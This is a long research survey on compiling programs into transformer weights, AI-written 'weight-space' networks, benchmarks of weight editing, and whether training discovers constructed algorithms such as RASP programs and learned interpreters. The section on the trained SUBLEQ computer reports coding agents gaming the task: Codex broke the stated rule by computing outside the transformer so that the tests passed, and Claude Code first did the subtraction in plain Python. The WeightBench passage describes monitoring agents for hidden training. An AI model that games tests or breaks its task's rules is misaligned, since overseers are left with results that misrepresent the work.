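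By then, an AI agent had already rebuilt a smaller version. A software architect with no background in machine learning had asked it to test the claims, and *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, describes how it did so in a day and a half from the post alone. Its machine has 12 opcodes, five active heads and 964 compiled parameters, and it uses the key with the minus sign. On every test program, its trace matched a conventional interpreter's token for token. The lookup was 35 times faster than a full scan at 50,000 entries. The agent also found the talk of convex hulls slightly misleading. Keys of the form (2j, −j²) lie on a parabola, so every address is on the hull and none can be ruled out. The lookup is fast because the scores have a single peak. A later version, *llm as computer*, has 55 opcodes and has completed runs of more than a million steps.

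The rebuild supports the design, but it doesn't confirm Percepta's exact speed or the full WebAssembly interpreter. It also leaves open the more basic objection that a language model can simply call a conventional interpreter. An ordinary processor executes billions of instructions per second. Even if starting an external program is slow, a developer could embed a normal WebAssembly interpreter in the software that runs the model.

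Tzamos answers that tool use is opaque, whereas every step of the trace is visible to the model, but a conventional interpreter can also print a log of its steps. Another argument, from austegard.com, is that gradients can pass through a compiled interpreter, so training could adjust the computation itself. This works only partly with hard attention. A tiny change to a query usually leaves the same entry on top, so the gradient carries no information about which address would have been better. Supporters also point out that tool calls interrupt the batches in which servers process many requests at once. That may be the best practical argument, but the post doesn't measure the effect, nor does it report any experiment in which a language model became better at anything because it contained the interpreter. Percepta's network is a separate machine that runs programs, and Tzamos presents combining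 it with a general language model as future work.

### A processor inside Qwen

Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer is a RISC-V processor compiled into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model from Alibaba. RISC-V is an open instruction set that real chips use. Agrawal then added a unit for vector arithmetic and called the result QwenPU. QwenPU can run a C program that implements stories260K, a language model with 260,000 parameters that writes children's stories.

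This is extremely slow because every instruction of the C program has to pass through the processor, which advances only when the host model, Qwen, generates a token. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) cites about 53,000 host tokens for each stories260K token. A stories260K token averages 2.11 characters, so each character takes about 25,000 host tokens.

LM² ("language model in a language model") removes the processor. Chawla and Dhiman trained their own small story generator and compiled its calculations directly into 40 new layers, which they placed before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. One pass through the new layers produces the next character.

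The main obstacle was the number format. Qwen uses bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but it rounds 257 down to 256. Sums in an ordinary neural network would soon exceed this limit, so Chawla and Dhiman trained a network whose sums never do. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its total z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The compiler tests this with the same pair of ReLUs as the adder in the SUBLEQ machine:

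ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ).

If z ranges from l to u, the largest number in this formula is u − θ + 1. The largest number in a mirrored formula, which tests whether z is below θ, is θ − l. These add up to u − l + 1, so if u and l differ by at most 511, at least one of them is 256 or less, and the compiler uses that formula. The first hidden layer adds 24 numbers between −7 and 7, so its totals span at most 336. In the next two layers, all weights are −1, 0 or 1, with at most 500 non-zero weights per neuron.

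The generator sees the last 16 characters directly. For anything earlier it has eight lookup tables, which record the character that followed a given short context the last time it occurred. This is a hand-designed form of induction. In short training runs with a smaller network, the tables improved the predictions from 1.379 to 1.274 bits per character. (Bits per character measure how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.)

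| | QwenPU | LM² |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Weights of the story generator | 260,000 | 5.7 million |
| Host tokens per character | About 25,000 | 1 |
| Bits per character | 0.894 | 1.145 |
| Size of the combined model | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB |

LM² predicts text less well than stories260K although it has about 22 times as many weights, so the restrictions probably make its predictions much worse. The characters in its stories become inconsistent within a few sentences. The 0.894 figure may make QwenPU look slightly better than it is, because Chawla and Dhiman measured it on the original stories260K, while QwenPU runs a version with 4-bit weights. The host token counts can't be converted into a speed-up, because the two systems have different hosts and layer counts. With the same 4B host, LM² takes up about 56 GB.

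Qwen, the host model, and the story-generating circuit share almost no computation. On ordinary text, every part of the circuit outputs exactly zero. On story characters, a flag makes Qwen's own layers contribute zero, so software can skip them while a story is in progress without changing the output. This allows 85 to 90 characters per second on one graphics card. The two models share a file, a layer format and the conversation, but no learned weights. To decide whether a message requests a story, an external program prompts Qwen with that question and compares its scores for "yes" and "no", which gave the right decision for 56 of 60 messages. Qwen then writes the story's first sentence, and the circuit continues from there.

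This separation protects the host model. After the merger, Qwen gave the same 32-token continuation as before on 15 of 16 prompts. The separation also means that the circuit does not improve Qwen's own understanding of stories. The arrangement resembles a tool call, with the tool stored in the same file as the model. Chawla and Dhiman did not compare it with running the small generator as a separate program, which they acknowledge may need fewer resources.

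### Arithmetic beside the original dimensions

A circuit can also run within the host's existing layers. *A CPU Inside an LLM* widens the residual stream of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and of Qwen 3.5 4B and builds an arithmetic unit in the new dimensions. No weights connect the new dimensions with the old ones, but normalisation rescales both together. A stored number x therefore reaches the next layer as λx, and the factor λ can vary more than 250-fold between tokens.

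The circuit solves this by storing a known reference value r next to x. Normalisation multiplies both by the same λ, so their ratio doesn't change. To compute the ratio, the construction uses the identity

(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr) · (−eᵘx) du = x/r, for positive r,

where u runs over all real numbers and SiLU is the smooth relative of ReLU in these models' gated MLPs. The network replaces the integral with a sum over gates whose scales grow exponentially. A different λ only changes which of the gates contribute most.

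On 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers, the Granite version got 99.17% right and the Qwen version 100%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, reached 42.2% and 61.7% after 12,800 examples. The circuits also return control to the host after the answer so it can finish its sentence, which worked in 98% to 100% of cases. As in LM², the host supplies the context and the circuit does the calculation.

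### Networks written by AI systems

Experts in compilers and transformers designed the systems described so far. In autumn 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a working network in a single reply, without running any code. They called the general idea weight-space programming. The network plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. It is a plain feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 32 units, not a transformer.

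In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, against 517 in the original. To test whether Astra was remembering a network from its training data, they asked it for networks that play the game with the board mirrored or upside down. These networks averaged 515, while a network for the standard game scored almost nothing on the altered boards.

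The MIT network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Its first layer computes where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and its second layer moves the paddle there. Many weights are in the hundreds, so the units in the second layer behave like on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues had two AI models translate one of Astra's networks into Python without running it. Both translations matched the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and none uses information about the bricks.

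The MIT researchers also trained a network of the same shape with reinforcement learning, and it scored only 25. That baseline is probably weak. Goworek and colleagues cite a tuned version of the same training method that scored 679, although the set-ups may differ. Plain code is a more useful comparison, and here the networks do worse:

| Model and game | Score of its Python program | Score of its network |
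|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Breakout | 580 | About 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Asterix | 301 | About 15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Breakout | 439 | 19 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Breakout | 129 | Below 5 |

Astra narrows the gap, but its networks still score only half to two-thirds as high as its programs. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the models first devise a program and then compile it into weights, and that the compiling is the new ability.

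If so, the method should struggle on tasks for which nobody knows a good program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without giving it access to any images. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same shape gives 97%. Fifty per cent is still far above the 10% expected from random guessing, so Astra turned a rough idea of what digits look like into working weights.

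In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents revise transformers over 30 to 50 rounds. The agents received a test score after each round but did no training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs with Opus 5.5 reached 100% on 2,000 new examples. The agents then spent most of their rounds shrinking the networks. The smallest network to reach 100% had a median of 166 parameters with Opus 5.5, 41,600 with Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 with Haiku 5.5.

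One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's method. It repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) until one number is zero. Starting from (12, 8), it gets (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), which further steps leave unchanged. Each step takes three ReLUs, because |A − B| is ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A), and the usual formula for the minimum reuses the first of these. The network repeats the step 1,000 times, which is exactly enough for 999 and 1. Larger inputs could need more steps, so a perfect test score doesn't show that the network works for all inputs.

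On four language tasks the networks were larger, at around 190,000 parameters, and less accurate. The best sentiment classifier has 1,515 word patterns, which the agent wrote by hand, and a rule that reverses praise after a word such as "not". At recognising paraphrases, the agents did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer.

### Writing into existing language models

In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an Opus 5.5 agent could add attention heads and MLP neurons to existing layers of two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B, and could run the model 50 times on batches of up to 512 prompts. One of its additions to Qwen multiplies 20-digit numbers using 100 heads and 6,252 neurons in the first 12 layers. The official versions for both models averaged 100% accuracy on lengths from 13 to 20 digits, although the agent had never run a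 model on more than six digits. LoRA with the same number of examples stayed below 1%.

These additions interact with the host more than the circuit in LM² does. They read from the host's activations which digit or name stands at a position, then do the calculation with new weights. A gate multiplies their output by zero unless the prompt has the expected form. On a million tokens of unrelated text, the combined models made exactly the same predictions as the originals. But because the additions depend on the prompt's form, some became less accurate when the researcher reworded the tasks.

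Additions for six subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, raised the Qwen model's overall score from 19.95 to 41.05. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scores about 35. The smaller model's scores on the other 18 subtasks did not change, so its reasoning had not improved in general.

The agent also had considerable help from a manual. For three of its five kinds of task, including multiplication, the manual described designs that had worked in earlier sessions. For the other two, it stated only what to compute and gave general advice, and 3 of the 20 sessions on those tasks ran out of time. Most of the finished additions for those two tasks were still perfect or nearly perfect, which suggests that the agent can design circuits and not just copy them.

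An earlier experiment on addition shows why high test scores don't prove that a circuit is correct. All ten sessions produced circuits that added numbers of up to 30 digits without an error in 3,000 test problems. But the agents reported that long carries can break them. In 44444 + 55556, the carry from the last column has to cross four columns whose digits add up to 9. The circuits can fail when there are between five and eight such columns in a row, depending on the session. In random numbers, one column in ten adds up to 9, so the chance that five particular columns all do is 1 in 100,000, and random tests would rarely reveal the fault.

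### How reliable the ability is

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks under stricter rules. The benchmark limits how often an agent may run the network and monitors its calculations for hidden training. Scores range from 0 to 1 and fall if an edit harms the network's other abilities. A 10% loss on the check for such harm lowers the score by 20%.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
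|---|---|---|
| Read a network's purpose from its weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Write a network from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repair a faulty network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Tell impossible edits from difficult ones | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only 9 of the 13 repair tasks. On the impossible edits, the Claude models did about as well as random guessing. No agent came close to repairing a language model as well as gradient-based training does. All the scores are lower bounds, because runs that triggered the monitoring count as zero until a person reviews them, and Marasini and colleagues had not yet reviewed any. Of the 77 runs with Opus 5.5, 11 count as zero for this reason.

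Results on language models look better when agents can test their edits. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) gave agents 152 tasks on models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and let them run the models but not use gradients. GPT-6.1 Sol scored best, with 51.0 out of 100, while the best open-weight agent scored 7.5. When the task was to teach a model new facts, 6 of 11 agents closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score. Two agents closed more than 90% of the gap for answer set programming, a logic language that rarely appears in training data. The effect of testing is hard to isolate because the tasks differ from those in WeightBench. Some of this success may come from trial and error instead of an understanding of the weights.

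## Whether training finds the constructed programs

A transformer can be large enough to run a hand-built program and still not learn it from examples. Researchers have tested this by training transformers on tasks for which a construction already exists. High accuracy on inputs similar to the training data is weak evidence that a network has learned the program, because it may rely on a shortcut that works only for the lengths and symbols in that data. Many experiments therefore also test longer inputs, and some compare the trained network's attention with the program's.

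### Networks of the size that RASP predicts

Weiss and colleagues included such experiments in the 2021 paper that introduced RASP. They trained transformers with as many layers and heads as their programs use, and then smaller ones. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Task | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer | Predicted layers and heads per layer |
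|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 | – | 2 layers, 1 head |
| Histogram, no start token | 99.9 | – | – | 91.9 | 1 layer, 2 heads |
| Double histogram | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 | 2 layers, 2 heads |
| Sort | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 | – | 2 layers, 1 head |
| List tokens by frequency | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 3 layers, 2 heads |
| Match one type of bracket | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | – | 2 layers, 1 head |
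| Match two types of bracket | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 | – | 3 layers, 1 head |

Reversing a sequence seems to need two layers. In the RASP program, layer 1 computes the length and layer 2 uses it to find the token at the mirrored position. A one-layer network has to set its attention before the length has been computed, and doubling its heads doesn't change that.

Removing a layer hardly hurts sorting. The RASP program works for any alphabet, but the training data used a limited one, and the one-layer networks appear to have learned a bucket sort that relies on this limit. Their attention is spread fairly evenly over the input, which is enough to count how often each token occurs. If there are two a's and one b, the MLP can then put a in positions 0 and 1 and b in position 2. The learned program is smaller than the one the designers wrote, but it works only for that alphabet.

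A network can reach good accuracy at the predicted size without using the predicted method. Weiss and colleagues compared attention patterns in trained networks with those in the programs on eight tasks and found a clear match only for the histogram with a start token. The network for reversal matched in part. Its second-layer head attended to the opposite position, as in the program, but its first-layer head favoured the last position, whose index also reveals the length, instead of attending to all positions equally. The patterns did not match on the other six tasks.

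Weiss and colleagues tested whether the networks could implement the intended programs by adding a term to the training loss that penalised differences between the network's attention and the program's. They did this for the double histogram, for sorting, and for listing tokens by frequency. All three networks then exceeded 99% accuracy, with attention similar to the program's. On the frequency task, the best of four networks trained without the added term had reached only 96%. The networks could therefore implement the programs, but ordinary training had produced different solutions.

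### Short programs and longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer trained on short examples of a task is likely to solve long ones if three conditions hold. First, a single transformer must be able to compute the correct next token at every input length. Second, a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, must be able to do the same. Third, the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

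RASP-L leaves out operations that transformers can express but probably won't learn in a general form. Its numbers are 8-bit integers, and a program may compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but may not do other arithmetic with them. Halving a position number, for example, is forbidden, because position encodings that support halving for 20 tokens won't necessarily support it for 50.

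Copying shows the effect of this restriction. If all the tokens in the prompt are different, the model can copy them by induction, where it finds its last written token in the prompt and writes the token that follows. If the prompt is "a b a a", an "a" the model has just written could match any of three in the prompt, so the model has to keep track of exact positions. Copying without repeated tokens has a short RASP-L program, but Zhou and colleagues could not write one for copying with repeats.

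Researchers trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Each example started at a random position in the context window so that all the position encodings were trained.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 150 after training on lengths up to 60 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
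| Sort | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | About 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy, two tokens that repeat | None found | Fails |
| Addition | None found | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

This agreement across the seven tasks could be a coincidence. Better evidence comes from changing a task's format so that a short program becomes possible. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit and let the model write down the running parity. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the prompt is "a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0" and the correct output is "+ c − d +". The model starts with + for even, and at each 1 it writes the label and then the opposite sign. Each step depends only on the last sign and the next 1, so the model needs no internal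 loop. With this format, most networks trained on more than 35 bits had perfect accuracy on 50 bits.

A similar change helped addition. Zhou and colleagues labelled matching digits and had the model write the answer from right to left, so that it could work out each carry from the digit it had just written. In the hardest sums, such as 381 + 619, a carry passes through every column. After training on more than 40 digits, most networks that wrote backwards solved 50-digit sums of this kind, while networks that wrote in the usual order failed. With labelled digits, the usual order also has a RASP-L program, but a much longer one. Networks using the usual order also generalised when trained on an even mix of short and long carries, which rules out shortcuts that ignore long ones.

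Writing out intermediate steps can also make generalisation worse. For the task of finding the most frequent token, Zhou and colleagues designed a scratchpad that looks natural to a person but requires a more complicated program than answering directly. Models trained with it generalised less well, as the conjecture predicts.

The conjecture concerns behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones. It is also hard to refute, because "short" has no exact threshold and failing to write a program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions the reasoning behind it. A small transformer might find a short program by chance, but a large one with random initial weights would probably mix many computations chaotically. The existence of a short program would then not make a task easy to learn. The passage offers no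 experiment to support this expectation.

### An exact criterion: C-RASP

C-RASP, or counting RASP, is more precise. Its programs count how many positions so far meet a condition and compare such counts. Whether a C-RASP program exists for a task is a mathematical question, so the prediction doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing programs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has such a program. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably to much longer strings on languages in C-RASP, but on the other languages accuracy collapsed soon after the training length.

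A theorem about an idealised learner also supports the criterion. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. For each length n, the learner considers a restricted class of finite-precision transformers, in which interactions depend on relative positions and vanish beyond a certain distance. Among those correct on every input up to length n, it picks one by a rule that favours simplicity. If the task has a C-RASP program, the transformer it picks is also correct on longer inputs once n is large enough.

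Gradient descent is not this learner, and the "large enough" training length is a serious problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP in general, the necessary length grows faster than any computable function of program size. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length from the size of a program, it could decide whether two programs define the same language by comparing their answers on every string up to that length. But no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of C-RASP programs.

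However, for a fragment of C-RASP that has the same power as fixed-precision transformers, an exponential training length is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the number of training examples also needs to grow only exponentially with the size of the smallest program, an exponential improvement on the earlier bound. It calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far, but notes that the lack of a computable bound leads to paradoxes. A task can have a C-RASP program, and so count as learnable, even though no realistic amount of training would be enough.

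Using C-RASP, Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles to length generalization, which are copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest of several matching entries. Many universality proofs rely on the second operation. The Turing machine simulation by Pérez and colleagues looks up the last symbol written to a tape cell, and Percepta's interpreter needs the last value written to an address. Hand-set weights can do this with one sharp lookup, but the theory gives no reason to expect that training will find a version that works at every length.

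Kraus and colleagues prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, every decision problem a C-RASP program can solve by writing out its steps is in TC⁰. Transformers that write out their steps are Turing complete in the sense that suitable weights exist, but this advantage disappears if a C-RASP program must produce the steps under these conditions. The counter-machine construction by Jiang and colleagues avoids this limit with a special position encoding, which nobody has yet used to train a language model.

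### Traces that a transformer can learn

Changing what the model writes can also avoid the limit. Kraus and colleagues give every tape cell its own token, a "signpost", so the vocabulary grows with the tape. They also record changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and its log contains 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. The cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now hold 1. The order of the entries no longer matters, so the model can compare two counts instead of searching for the latest entry, and C-RASP handles such comparisons well. With both techniques, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the trace is only a constant factor longer than the machine's run.

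In experiments with 25-million-parameter transformers, the new formats also helped under ordinary training. On parity, a trace that records changes generalised to twice the training length, while a naive trace failed. On a task that tracks the order of five objects, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved generalisation further. Kraus and colleagues report the three best seeds for each format, selected on validation data that included longer inputs, so the results show what training can find with some luck rather than what it typically finds.

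Turing Programs, a format that Hou and colleagues proposed, handle the copying problem differently. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copies the previous state at every step with a small local change, much as a Turing machine alters one cell at a time. This gives robust length generalization on individual algorithms, with a separate model for each. According to Kraus and colleagues, however, the method does not allow repeated sequences of tokens in the input and the trace. This restriction makes copying easier, for the same reason as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, but it also means the format cannot express every computation.

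### When the training data determine a program

RASP-L and C-RASP make predictions about tasks. Shaw and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a given set of training examples is enough to determine a given ALTA program. They could ask this about each rule separately because ALTA compiles a program's MLP function into a list of transition rules. They call a rule set minimal for some data if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change an output on those data.

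Their theorem covers a setting with a lot of help. The MLP receives the correct variable values at every step of the program's execution and has to produce the correct new ones, while the compiler supplies all the attention weights. The training loss is

loss = α · (sum of absolute MLP weights) + (total error of the MLP's outputs), with α between 0 and 1.

Shaw and colleagues prove that if the rules are minimal, every small change to a single compiled weight raises the loss, and that if they are not, at least one such change does not. If a rule never applies in the training data, the weight that carries its output has no effect on the error, so moving that weight towards zero lowers the loss by reducing the penalty. If the rule does apply somewhere, changing the weight by a small amount ε raises the error by at least |ε| and reduces the penalty by at most α|ε|, so the loss goes up. Similar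 arguments cover the other weights.

This guarantee is modest, because changing two weights together might still lower the loss, and training may never come near the compiled weights. But the criterion lets us make predictions without any training, by deleting the parts of a program that are never used on the training data and checking whether the rest still works on the test data.

Shaw and colleagues tested this on their three parity programs, with training strings of up to 20 bits and test strings of up to 40. The program that passes the parity along by position number loses its encodings for positions beyond 20, so it should fail on longer strings. The version that reads from "one position to the left" uses all seven of its rules even on short strings, so it should work at any length. The program that counts the ones should handle long strings with few ones, but it has no rule left for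 21 ones.

| Training method | Lengths 21–40 | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the program with relative positions | 100% | 100% |
| Steps of the program with position numbers | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of the counting program | 78% | 50% |
| Inputs and answers only, best of eight set-ups | 65% | 52% |

All the networks reached 100% on strings of up to 20 bits. Those trained on a program's steps then behaved as predicted on longer strings. The last row describes ordinary training, without any steps. Some of these networks had 40 layers with shared weights, enough to run the sequential program on every test string, but none learned it. Those with relative positions generalised only to long strings with a familiar number of ones, as the counting program does. On strings with slightly more than 20 ones, their answers depended only on the number of ones.

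The result is also a problem for the idea that training finds the simplest program. The counting program needs 31 rules for these data and the sequential one only seven, but the counting program runs in a single layer. In this experiment, training seems to have favoured fewer layers over fewer rules. A theory based on simplicity therefore needs a definition of simplicity, and the number of rules appears to be the wrong measure here.

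On SCAN, the gap between what the data determine and what training finds is even wider. ALTA's program still solves all the test examples, even in the most difficult splits, when everything the training set doesn't use is removed. Ordinary transformers fitted the training set with as few as two layers, but their accuracy never exceeded 11% on the split that tests longer examples. More depth did not help, and with shared weights and relative positions, accuracy fell from 11% with 2 layers to 5% with 256. The data were sufficient to determine the program if its variables were already known, but the networks had to find the variables as well.

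Deep networks are also hard to train in practice. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) reports that training transformers of 40 or more layers on parity failed without some form of normalisation. ALTA's compiled models leave out normalisation, so the compiler had to be changed before training could start from its weights.

### Telling the network how often to loop

Supervising every variable requires a finished program. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) presents a training method that requires much less. It considers tasks that can be solved by repeating a RASP-L program a number of times that depends on the input. These include copying, parity and addition, which are difficult to solve in a single pass.

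The network is a looped transformer trained only on inputs and final answers. It is trained to produce the answer after a specific number of passes that grows with the example's difficulty. The intermediate states are not supervised. At test time, the number of passes adapts to the input. Networks trained this way generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines on these tasks.

The looped networks that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity also shared weights, but they used a fixed number of layers for every input, so training never linked longer strings to more passes. This may explain much of the difference, though the two sets of experiments were not a controlled comparison. If so, a loop in the architecture is not enough by itself, and training also requires some information about how the work divides into steps.

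### A trained SUBLEQ computer

An interpreter suits learning by steps because every program repeats the same operation. A network that can correctly execute one SUBLEQ instruction from any state can run every program that fits in its memory. The training data can therefore be single steps from random programs, which a conventional interpreter can generate in whatever quantity is needed.

Papailiopoulos first asked a student to build a looped transformer that runs SUBLEQ, but the student could not get it to work in a couple of weeks. About two years later, in 2026, Papailiopoulos gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They could train the transformer or set its weights by hand, but were not allowed to write SUBLEQ's logic as ordinary code inside the network. Both agents tried to train it and failed.

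Codex then gradually broke the rule. Its code fetched the operands before the transformer received them, rounded the results and supplied the branch decision. The resulting system passed all the tests even though much of the computation took place outside the transformer. Claude Code's first hand-coded version also did the subtraction in plain Python and replaced softmax attention with something else. When Papailiopoulos objected, it built a genuine transformer with hand-set weights and argued that three layers are too few. This transformer has four layers, compared with nine or ten in the machine by Giannou and colleagues. It uses a separate token for every integer, about 65,000 in all, so it would not scale to 32-bit numbers.

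Training succeeded only after Papailiopoulos made the problem smaller. The final model, which Claude Code trained, has 4.9 million parameters in six standard layers. Its input has 33 tokens, one for the program counter and one for each of 32 memory cells, which hold numbers from −128 to 127. Papailiopoulos suggested the switch to a vocabulary of 256 byte values, and he considers it possibly the most important reason for the success.

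An instruction changes only two of the 33 tokens, so a network that copies its input gets 94% of them right. To make the network learn the instruction, the loss function weighted errors on the changed tokens 100 times as heavily as errors on the others.

The model made no errors on about 3,700 single steps that were not in its training data. It also ran complete programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication, division and square roots, and got more than 99.5% of about 800 test runs right. The longest correct run took 61 steps to compute the square root of 100. The training data contained no complete runs, but it included single steps from multiplication programs, so multiplication was not entirely new.

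Almost all the remaining errors were copying errors. The model always computed the changed tokens correctly, but it occasionally miscopied one of the roughly 30 cells that should have stayed the same. These errors matter in a loop because a wrong value stays in memory. With an error in one step out of a thousand, about 6% of 61-step runs would contain a mistake. The hand-built machine is designed to copy these cells and round away any errors, whereas the trained model has to learn to copy. The 100-fold weighting that made it learn subtraction also reduced the relative penalty for copying errors.

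The small number range makes the result less impressive. There are only 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, few enough for a network of this size to memorise many of the differences instead of learning to borrow across digits. Codex had attempted 24-bit numbers, and its networks learned where to write and when to branch but computed large values incorrectly. Papailiopoulos also concludes that width matters more than depth, because a 6-layer network did far better than a 12-layer one of half the width. But the wider network had twice as many parameters, so the comparison does not separate the effect of width from that of parameter count.

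The post reports the trained model's accuracy but does not analyze its circuit. The model may fetch, subtract, write and branch in the same order as the hand-built machine, or it may work quite differently.

### A learned interpreter for a larger language

Xu and colleagues used the same idea for MicroPy, a small language with procedures, conditionals, recursion and objects whose attributes can change. It has no built-in arithmetic, so a program adds numbers by working through lists of bits. A program runs in small steps of two kinds. A retrieval looks up something such as a variable's current value, and a rewrite simplifies an expression, for example by replacing "if true then x else y" with x.

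The transformer has 59.5 million parameters and predicts one such step at a time. An external rule called PENCIL then applies the step to the text. When a sub-computation finishes, PENCIL deletes the intermediate work and keeps the result, as a computer does when a function returns. The text therefore grows with the memory a program needs, not with its running time.

Xu and colleagues trained the model on random, meaningless programs and tested it on 252 programs written by people. These copy, flip, add and multiply strings of bits, or check and solve small logic puzzles. The model predicted every token correctly across about 225,000 steps. The longest run had 7,552 steps, roughly 60 times the limit for the random training programs. But PENCIL turns a long computation into many short ones, so no test input exceeded 2,200 tokens, well below the 4,096 that the model could receive in training.

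The perfect score also depended on careful preparation of the training data. Besides sampling random programs, Xu and colleagues wrote a generator to produce rare situations, including two that they expected to cause trouble. Models trained with too few examples of these situations failed. One had to copy a list of 52 changes to objects, longer than any in its training data. It copied 17 entries, wrote the wrong object's name in the 18th, and then copied the rest correctly. The right name appeared in the text just before, but it was not among the model's ten most likely choices. Another model's training data contained no procedures without arguments. It got 7 tokens wrong in 3,544 steps of a program that used one, and the whole program failed.

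Adding more examples of both situations fixed these failures, though this result comes from a single training run. Any remaining gaps are hard to find by testing, because a model can run hundreds of programs perfectly and still fail on a construct missing from its training data. With a compiled interpreter, a programmer can read the list of rules and check that none is missing.

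## How trained models follow variables and state

A trained network doesn't come with a list of rules, so researchers use causal interventions to find out how it tracks variables. In the most common method, called activation patching or an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

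*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to code, cites earlier work showing that the results can vary a lot with the metric and the way researchers set up the comparison. A successful patch shows that an activation contributes to the answer in that setup, but it does not fully explain the algorithm. Most of the detailed evidence comes from toy models trained on one artificial task or from language models that answer questions in plain English, and very little comes from models of code.

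### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs like this shortened one:

```
b = 8
d = 5
q = b
m = d
z = q
#z:
```

The last line asks for the value of z, which is 8 because z is set to q, q to b, and b to 8. The full programs have 16 assignments, of which one to four belong to the chain that leads to the answer. The others are distractors, and some branch off from that chain. In early experiments, networks solved simpler programs with shortcuts, such as favouring the longest chain, so Wu and colleagues generated programs with several long chains.

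The network has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, and 37.8 million parameters. It learned from 450,000 programs, without any earlier training on text or code, and its accuracy rose in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but seldom the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Relies on the numbers in lines 1 and 2 |
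| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

The shortcut from the middle phase works fairly well because line 1 always contains a number and long chains often start there. Training runs with five other random seeds went through the same phases.

To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original, one location at a time. In the example, they would change the 8 to a 3 and record which patches make the network answer 3. The number moves along the right-hand sides of the assignments, from the 8 in the first line to the b in "q = b" and then to the q in "z = q". Heads in layers 6 and 7 make the first copy, and heads in layers 7 to 9 make the next two. Three heads in layer 11 then move the number to the position where the network writes its answer. One head in layer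 8 is used in both the second and third steps.

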